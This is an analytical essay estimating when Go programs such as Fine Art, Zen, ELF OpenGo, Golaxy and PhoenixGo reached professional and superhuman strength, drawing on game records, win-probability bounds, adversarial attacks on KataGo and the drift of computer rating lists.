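| PhoenixGo, online | Over 200–0 | Professionals, programs and amateurs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 98% |
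| Leela Zero, online | No complete score | Anonymous accounts | 1 GTX 1060 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| HanDol, January 2019 | 5–0 | Leading South Koreans | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 55% |
| HanDol, against Lee | 1–0 | Retiring former champion | Unknown | Unknown | None | 5% |
| HanDol, against Lee | 1–1 | Same | Unknown | Unknown | Two stones | 3% |

No result in the table meets the superhuman test. The lower bound from ELF's 20 games is too low, and PhoenixGo's streak includes too many games against opponents of unknown strength. Golaxy comes close, but not all of its opponents were among the world's best.

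That does not make these programs likely to be weaker than the threshold. A program with a 90% chance of winning each game would win 20 in a row only 12% of the time, while one with a 98% chance would do so 67% of the time. ELF was therefore more likely to be above the threshold than just below it, especially given its other 27 wins. I think the case for Golaxy and PhoenixGo is good but less secure, because it depends heavily on games that their own developers counted.

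### Beating strong programs with unusual play

The main objection to calling any of these programs superhuman came from 2022 onward, when Wang and colleagues showed that an attacking program could reliably beat KataGo. The attacker led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. A stronger version of the attack worked even when KataGo ran ten million simulations a move.

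Amateurs can beat the attacking program, but the team's Go expert learned its method and used it without a computer's help to win convincingly against a range of strong programs.

Training against the attack has helped, but has not removed the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports two later attacks on KataGo, whose developers had added examples of the original attack to its training. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which ran 4,096 simulations a move. The developers added that attacker's positions in February 2024, but another attacker then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move.

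How much the method discovered in 2022 matters for the dates depends on what "superhuman" means. If it means that no person can find a reliable way to win, the programs of 2018 and 2019 may never have qualified. A professional who had known the method might have spoiled ELF's perfect record. The narrower tests used here measure how often a program beat the best players when they played as well as they knew how. The 2022 discovery does not change the results of games played in 2018, so it does not move those dates.

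A bound of 86% or 94% applies to future opponents only if they play much like the previous ones, and someone who has studied the program's mistakes will not. According to computer-go.info, the randomness in a program's play makes such preparation harder. It stops an opponent from repeating a winning game move for move, but it offers little protection against a mistake that the program makes about a whole class of positions.

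Ordinary strong play has still not brought professionals level with the programs. Shin won games in July 2026 with careful openings and accurate endgames, but he needed a two-stone handicap.

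## The order in which the programs arrived and the gaps between them

Results against people can be used to estimate when a program reached a given level. The date lies between the last result that fails the test for that level and the first later result that passes, assuming that the program did not get weaker in the meantime, for example by moving to a slower machine. A wide gap between the two results often means only that nobody arranged the right games.

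### Dating Fine Art and Zen

Fine Art went from about 5 kyu on 4 March 2016 to professional level by 28 November. By then it had scored 6–2 against Ke Jie and Park Junghwan on the days for which Tencent reported results. It probably reached that level in the second half of those nine months, since Tencent put it only just above amateur 6 dan at the end of June.

The date Fine Art reached top-professional level depends on which games count. By ez4u's count, Ke won seven of his eight games against it up to 10 February 2017, and a program equal to Ke would do that badly only 3.5% of the time. But Fine Art had also won five of six games against Park, and its combined score of 6–8 against the two is quite likely for a program at top-professional level, so its losses to Ke do not prove that it was still below that level. The later date is firmer, since a user in Uberdude's thread on the UEC Cup,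 citing a report of 19 March, also reports 13 straight losses for Ke.

The same February games do rule out superhuman strength. Even if Tencent's total is right and Fine Art had won three of the eight, a program with a 90% chance of winning each game would win three or fewer only about once in 2,300 sets of eight. The next fairly convincing evidence is the 30–4 score in two-stone games in January 2018, eleven months later. Fine Art may have become superhuman well before then. Its 16–3 score in the slower games of April 2017 is consistent with that, because a program that wins 90% of its games would win 16 or fewer out of 19 about 29% of the time.

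Zen played six games against professionals in 2016 with a two-stone handicap in its favor and won three. A program at professional level would win three or fewer 4.8% of the time if a stone is worth 200 Elo points, and less than 1% of the time if a stone is worth 300. Zen had therefore not reached professional level by 23 August 2016, at least on the server without a GPU that it used that day.

Zen's arrival is harder to date. Besides its 16 even games at organised events, Zen played training games with Japan's national squad in July 2017. Go4Go records wins over Iyama Yuta and Mutsuura Yuta on 4 July, then a loss to Ida Atsushi and wins over two 1-dan professionals on 19 July. These games bring Zen's total to 14–7, which still falls short of the test because a program with an even chance of winning each game would do at least that well 9% of the time.

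Mi, Park and Iyama were much stronger than the average professional, so it is reasonable to leave out Zen's games against them, which it split 3–3. Against everyone else from March 2017 on, Zen scored 9–2, which is enough to pass. The last of those wins was over Cho Chikun on 7 April 2018. Without that win, the score is 8–2, and a program evenly matched with its opponents would do at least that well 5.5% of the time.

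By this reckoning Zen reached professional level just as it retired, which is hard to believe. Nearly all the evidence was available by July 2017, and one more win that month would have made the date nine months earlier. The result also depends on the starting point, since adding the four even games of late 2016 gives a record of 11–4, which just misses the 5% standard.

| Program and level | Last result showing it had not arrived | First result showing it had |
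|---|---|---|
| Fine Art, professional | 4 March 2016 | 28 November 2016 |
| Fine Art, top-professional | 4 March 2016 | March 2017 |
| Fine Art, superhuman | 10 February 2017 | January 2018, probably |
| Zen, professional | 23 August 2016 | 7 April 2018, probably by July 2017 |
| Zen, top-professional | 23 August 2016 | None |
| Zen, superhuman | 22 March 2017 | None |

### Dating the other programs

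CGI was clearly still below professional level in July 2016. Besides its games against professionals in Vancouver that month, it received two stones against two amateur 6-dans and lost to both, according to computer-go.info. In all, it won one of five games with a two-stone handicap. A professional-level program would do that badly about 0.2% of the time, even if each stone were worth 200 rating points.

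Most of the later programs have no recorded bad results against professionals, because their makers kept them private until they were strong. The date when work on a program began can serve as a starting point instead. NHN worked on HanDol for ten months before releasing it in December 2017. PhoenixGo and Leela Zero followed the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017, and Facebook began ELF OpenGo in early 2018.

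| Program | Not yet at professional level | Professional level by | Top-professional level by | Superhuman level by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGI | 26 July 2016 | | | |
| HanDol | About February 2017 | January 2019 | January 2019, if its five opponents ranked near the top ten | |
| PhoenixGo | October 2017 | April 2018 | | |
| Leela Zero | October 2017 | | | |
| Golaxy | | April 2018 | April 2018, probably | |
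| ELF OpenGo | Early 2018 | May 2018 | May 2018 | |

A blank means that there are too few counted games to settle the question. CGI's two wins over Chou Chun-Hsun in even games are not enough, and nobody counted Leela Zero's games against professionals. PhoenixGo's date is based on the assumption, which is very likely true, that at least five of its 200 straight wins were over professionals.

When Golaxy reached top-professional level depends on how strong its opponents were. Its 28–2 score puts it at least 240 Elo points above them on average, so it had reached that level unless they averaged more than 240 points below the world's top ten. That would be a weak group, since only 124 points separated the players ranked third and thirtieth in the world when ELF played the South Koreans.

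### Which programs can be put in order

One program certainly reached a level before another if its "arrived by" date is earlier than the other's "not yet" date. Fine Art had reached professional level by November 2016, before work began on HanDol, PhoenixGo, Leela Zero or ELF. It also reached top-professional level before PhoenixGo, Leela Zero or ELF existed.

The dates do not show whether Fine Art or Zen reached professional level first. The autumn 2016 date is well supported for Fine Art but is a guess for Zen. Zen scored 2–2 in even games that autumn, which is the average result for a professional-level program, but a considerably weaker program could easily score the same. CGI may have reached that level before either, though this is unlikely because it started work on a value network later.

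PhoenixGo, Golaxy and ELF cannot be ordered because their first convincing results came within about a week of each other, and any of them could have been strong for weeks or months before that. HanDol's result came nine months later, but NHN had released the program in December 2017, so it may have reached professional level before ELF.

Fine Art is the only program with even a probable date for reaching superhuman level. It probably got there before ELF, since the ELF network that beat the South Koreans dated from April 2018. Whether it also preceded PhoenixGo is less certain, because PhoenixGo began playing on Fox within two weeks of Fine Art's win over Ke, who had a two-stone handicap.

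### Pooled scores between programs

Games between programs can show which was stronger even when neither has a good record against people. The table combines games from several competitions but includes only those with a known result, so a few scores may be incomplete.

| Pair | Years | Score | Bound on the first program's winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art and Golaxy | 2018–2019 | 12–2 | At least 61% |
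| Fine Art and Zen | 2017 | 4–1 | At least 34% |
| Fine Art and Leela Zero | 2018 | 3–0 | At least 37% |
| Fine Art and PhoenixGo | 2018 | 2–2 | At least 10% |
| CGI and Fine Art | 2017 | 1–0 | At least 5% |
| CGI and Zen | 2017 | 1–1 | At least 3% |
| PhoenixGo and Leela Zero | 2018 | 2–0 | At least 22% |
| Leela Zero and Golaxy | 2018–2019 | 2–0 | At least 22% |
| Golaxy and ELF OpenGo | 2018 | 3–3 | At least 15% |

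Fine Art and Golaxy are the only two leading programs whose games against each other rule out an even match, so years of tournaments established which program was stronger for just one pair. Developers can compare programs much more reliably in their own tests because they can run hundreds of games. ELF won 980 of 998 games against the April 2018 version of Leela Zero, which leaves no doubt that ELF was stronger.

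Fine Art's 4–1 score against Zen suggests a lead of about 240 Elo points, or roughly one stone, but is consistent with anything from a deficit of 115 points to a lead of almost 800. The timing of its one loss also gives no sign that the gap changed during 2017. If Fine Art's lead had stayed the same all year, the loss would still have fallen in one of the two August games 40% of the time.

Fine Art won 22 and lost 6 of its known games against Zen, CGI, PhoenixGo, Golaxy, Leela Zero and ELF, which implies an average lead of about 225 Elo points, with a lower bound of 85. Half of those games were against Golaxy. Without them the score is 10–4, and a program would do at least that well against an equal opponent 9% of the time. Fine Art was probably the strongest of the group, but most of the evidence comes from its games against Golaxy.

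### How Zen won a world title and then lost to Mi Yuting

Zen won the World AI Go Open in Ordos in August 2017 and lost an even game to Mi in March 2018. According to the American Go Association, Hassabis put both Fine Art and Zen at around 9-dan level in May 2017. If he was right, the best program apart from AlphaGo could still have been about as strong as Mi, rather than far better than any human, which would be consistent with both results.

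Zen also may not have been the best program at Ordos, since three equally strong leaders could easily have produced the same results. The loss to Mi is equally weak evidence, because even with a 70% chance of beating him, Zen would have lost three games in ten.

The two results also measure different skills. Zen threw away its lead against Mi, as it often did, but CGI made the decisive mistake in the final at Ordos.

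Zen's hardware may have differed too. The program ran on four Titan X cards at the UEC Cup, but on one GTX 1080 at the *Autumn 2017 Slow KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2017), three weeks after Ordos. Nobody published what it ran on against Mi, so hardware could have made that version of Zen stronger or weaker than the one that won the title.

### Could hardware explain the gaps?

Fine Art's lead over Golaxy is the best-measured gap between two leading programs, and a difference in hardware could explain all of it. In a later forum thread, *Bot strength*, the user wineandgolover writes that Fine Art supposedly used hundreds of GPUs. No figure is available for Golaxy.

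How much this matters depends on how much a program gains from doubling its computing power. ELF gained about 200 points per doubling against copies of itself. At that rate, Golaxy would have needed only two or three times as much hardware to erase a gap of 240 to 310 points. The largest AlphaGo clusters gained only about 42 points per doubling, and at that rate Golaxy would have needed more than 50 times as much. Golaxy's gain per doubling was probably between these two rates, so the gap could be due to Tencent's budget as much as its software.

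Hardware is less of a problem for the dates, unless the machines were very different. Zen had not yet reached professional level when it ran on a server without a GPU, but the same software might have done so that summer on a better machine.

### Absent programs and misleading dates

Fine Art was stronger than Zen in 2017, although Zen won more titles. The website computer-go.info lists nine computer Go events that year, of which Zen won six, Fine Art two and Aya one, but Fine Art beat Zen in four of their five games. Five of Zen's titles came from KGS events with two to six entrants. In one of these, the slow tournament in September, Aya was the only opponent, and Zen won all eight games.

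When programs miss a tournament, the order of champions can also be mistaken for the order in which programs reached superhuman play, as with Golaxy's AI Ryusei title in 2018. The dating method avoids this mistake because it uses a program's results against people, which don't depend on which other programs entered a tournament.

Secrecy still affects the "arrived by" dates. Golaxy had 28 wins over professionals about two weeks after its launch, so its developers must have had a strong version beforehand. For Golaxy and HanDol, the dates reflect when the companies wanted publicity more than when the programs became strong.

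Anonymous accounts can cause the opposite error, making one program look like several. Before the 2017 UEC Cup, Uberdude wrote in pookpooi's thread that there were supposedly several professional-level Chinese programs, and gave Xing Tian as an example. pookpooi called Xing Tian and Fine Art "two strong AI". That August, another user explained in *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017* that Xing Tian was also Fine Art. Anyone counting accounts in early 2017 would have overestimated how far the methods had spread.

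Shared networks explain the middle of the tournament tables better than they explain the leaders. Facebook and the WeChat team did not release their networks until May 2018, so neither ELF nor PhoenixGo could have used the other's network to get its April results. Leela Zero's network was public earlier, but it was far weaker than ELF that April, so copying it would not have produced those results.

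It is harder to rule out that closed programs learned from open ones in later results. wineandgolover mentions a rumour that, within weeks of a KataGo release, at least one closed program began playing a sequence that KataGo favoured, but could not confirm it. If closed programs did learn this way, the developers of Fine Art and Golaxy had an advantage that nobody could check, because they could study their rivals' networks without publishing their own.

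### The AlphaGo Zero paper and the spring of 2018

DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero paper in October 2017. By early May 2018, PhoenixGo, Golaxy and ELF all had strong results against professionals. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the paper caused these results.

Three programs, Fine Art, Zen and CGI, probably reached professional level in the 21 months between the two AlphaGo papers. Three more did so in about the next six and a half months. If all six had arrived at random times over the whole period, there would have been about a 15% chance of at least three arriving in the last six and a half months, so the faster pace could be chance.

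The public dates are also probably closer together than the dates when the programs became superhuman. The event at Fuzhou gave the Golaxy and PhoenixGo teams a reason to show their programs in the same week, and Facebook announced its program a few days later.

The developers' own accounts are much better evidence. The WeChat team followed the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Facebook's researchers set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero. The paper was clearly a cause of these programs' success, but without it they might still have reached professional level later with the methods of the first AlphaGo paper, as CGI did.

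The case is weaker for other programs. NHN began work on HanDol months before the paper came out. Fine Art won 98 of 99 games against people in November 2017. Tencent had had only about a month to read the paper, change the program and train it, so some of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. In March 2017, Tencent's Yao Xing credited Fine Art's progress to constant play against some of the world's best players, according to Yang. The January 2018 upgrade could have used AlphaGo Zero's methods, but the timing cannot show whether it did.

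### Attempts at a common scale

A single rating list for all these programs would settle many questions that tournaments left open. The longest-running attempt at one is CGOS, the Computer Go Server, where programs play each other continuously. Yamashita (2021) published the server's code in *CGOS source on github*, and the discussion that followed shows that the server's long-term ratings had drifted badly.

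Rémi Coulom connected a version of Crazy Stone with the same neural network and hardware as his 2018 version. He expected the two to be almost equally strong, but the old version had a rating of 4,065 and the new one received 3,618. He put the drift in ratings at about 450 points in three years, which is more than the estimated gap between Fine Art and Golaxy.

Coulom suspected that the drift came from the disappearance of older Monte Carlo programs. These had easily beaten GNU Go and easily lost to neural-network programs, so the newest programs could reach ratings far above GNU Go's in two steps. Without them, a program was rated directly on its games against GNU Go, and its rating could not rise as high.

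CGOS had separate eras dominated by Zen, Leela Zero and KataGo, with few games between Zen and Leela Zero. Yamashita compared this to Japanese chess, or shogi, in which women and men seldom played each other, so few results connected the two groups. The leading woman had a rating of 1,578 when he included her games against other women, but 1,286 from her games against men alone. When Yamashita treated the two versions of Crazy Stone on CGOS as one program, its rating became 3,778, but Zen's fell only from 3,999 to 3,968.

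Repeated openings were another source of error. David Wu said that some pairs of programs might play the same complicated corner sequence, the "flying dagger", in as many as 30% of their games. If one program misjudges a move there, it starts many games at a disadvantage, and its score mostly reflects that one mistake. Wu suggested starting games from many positions taken from professional play, with each program playing both colours. That would only reduce the problem, because some programs also misread ladders. Crazy Stone, running only 15 playouts a move, won two games against a much stronger version of Leela Zero through nearly the same ladder.

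Smaller rating lists can control the conditions better. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the KataGo paper, rated ELF, KataGo and a series of Leela Zero networks from about 21,000 games, with every program using 1,600 simulations a move. The last several Leela Zero networks, numbered up to 225, rated well above ELF. The project had reached only number 178 by late September 2018, so Leela Zero probably overtook the released ELF network some time after that. This is the best available date for Leela Zero's rise, but it is based only on games between programs. Equal simulation counts also favour large networks, which take longer to run each simulation.

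xela's home ratings show how much that matters. In October 2018 xela ran PhoenixGo's network in Leela Zero's software on a PC with one graphics card.

| Network | Rating at 1 minute a game | Rating at 5 minutes a game |
|---|---|---|
| ELF | 3,717 | 4,544 |
| Leela Zero, number 157 | 3,780 | 4,457 |
| PhoenixGo | 3,156 | 4,133 |

At both speeds, PhoenixGo was several hundred points below a Leela Zero network small enough to run quickly at home, although it had beaten Leela Zero twice at Fuzhou that April. Leela Zero had improved since then, but xela also expected PhoenixGo to overtake network 157 in slower games. The order of these programs may reverse with enough time or hardware, and if so, no single ranking can be right for both a home PC and a tournament.

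None of these lists includes Fine Art or Golaxy. One project tried to cover more programs by estimating ratings from real games and was active from October 2018 to December 2020, according to ecosyste.ms' *GoAIRatings*. In the thread by Vargo and colleagues, gennan objected that the project did not explain where its ranks came from.

A newer program can also judge old games move by move from the game records alone. *PGD* (2022) did this with KataGo for about 98,000 games between human professionals, recording KataGo's estimates of the winning chance and the score, and the moves it recommended. The paper uses KataGo partly because ELF and early versions of Leela Zero give no score estimate and cannot adjust to different komi.

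The same method could compare Zen's games from 2017 with Golaxy's from 2019, but counting lost points would understate Zen's strength. Zen gave up points when it was ahead, so many of its harmless moves would count as mistakes.

*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) proposes measuring a network's strength without matches, by comparing its immediate choice of moves with those a full search finds. Search would not improve a perfect network's choices. The paper applies the method to KataGo's networks, using 915 games between strong amateurs on KGS. The method requires access to the network, so outsiders cannot use it on Fine Art.

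AlphaGo still cannot be placed on any scale, for the same reason. Wang and colleagues note that nobody has compared KataGo with AlphaGo Zero directly, and expect only that the two are not wildly different. In wineandgolover's thread, Uberdude judged that Leela Zero and KataGo were stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, even with only tens of thousands of playouts a move. He had reviewed the games, and the newer programs' alternative moves looked convincing to him, but he admitted he had no solid proof.

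Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026 gives a new measure of KataGo's strength against the best human player. Anyone with a suitable computer could now play the released versions of ELF, PhoenixGo and Leela Zero against KataGo and use the results to estimate their strength relative to his. The estimates would be rough, because the match had only three games and comparing programs through games against each other introduces the usual errors. Only the developers of Fine Art and Golaxy could run these games for their programs.
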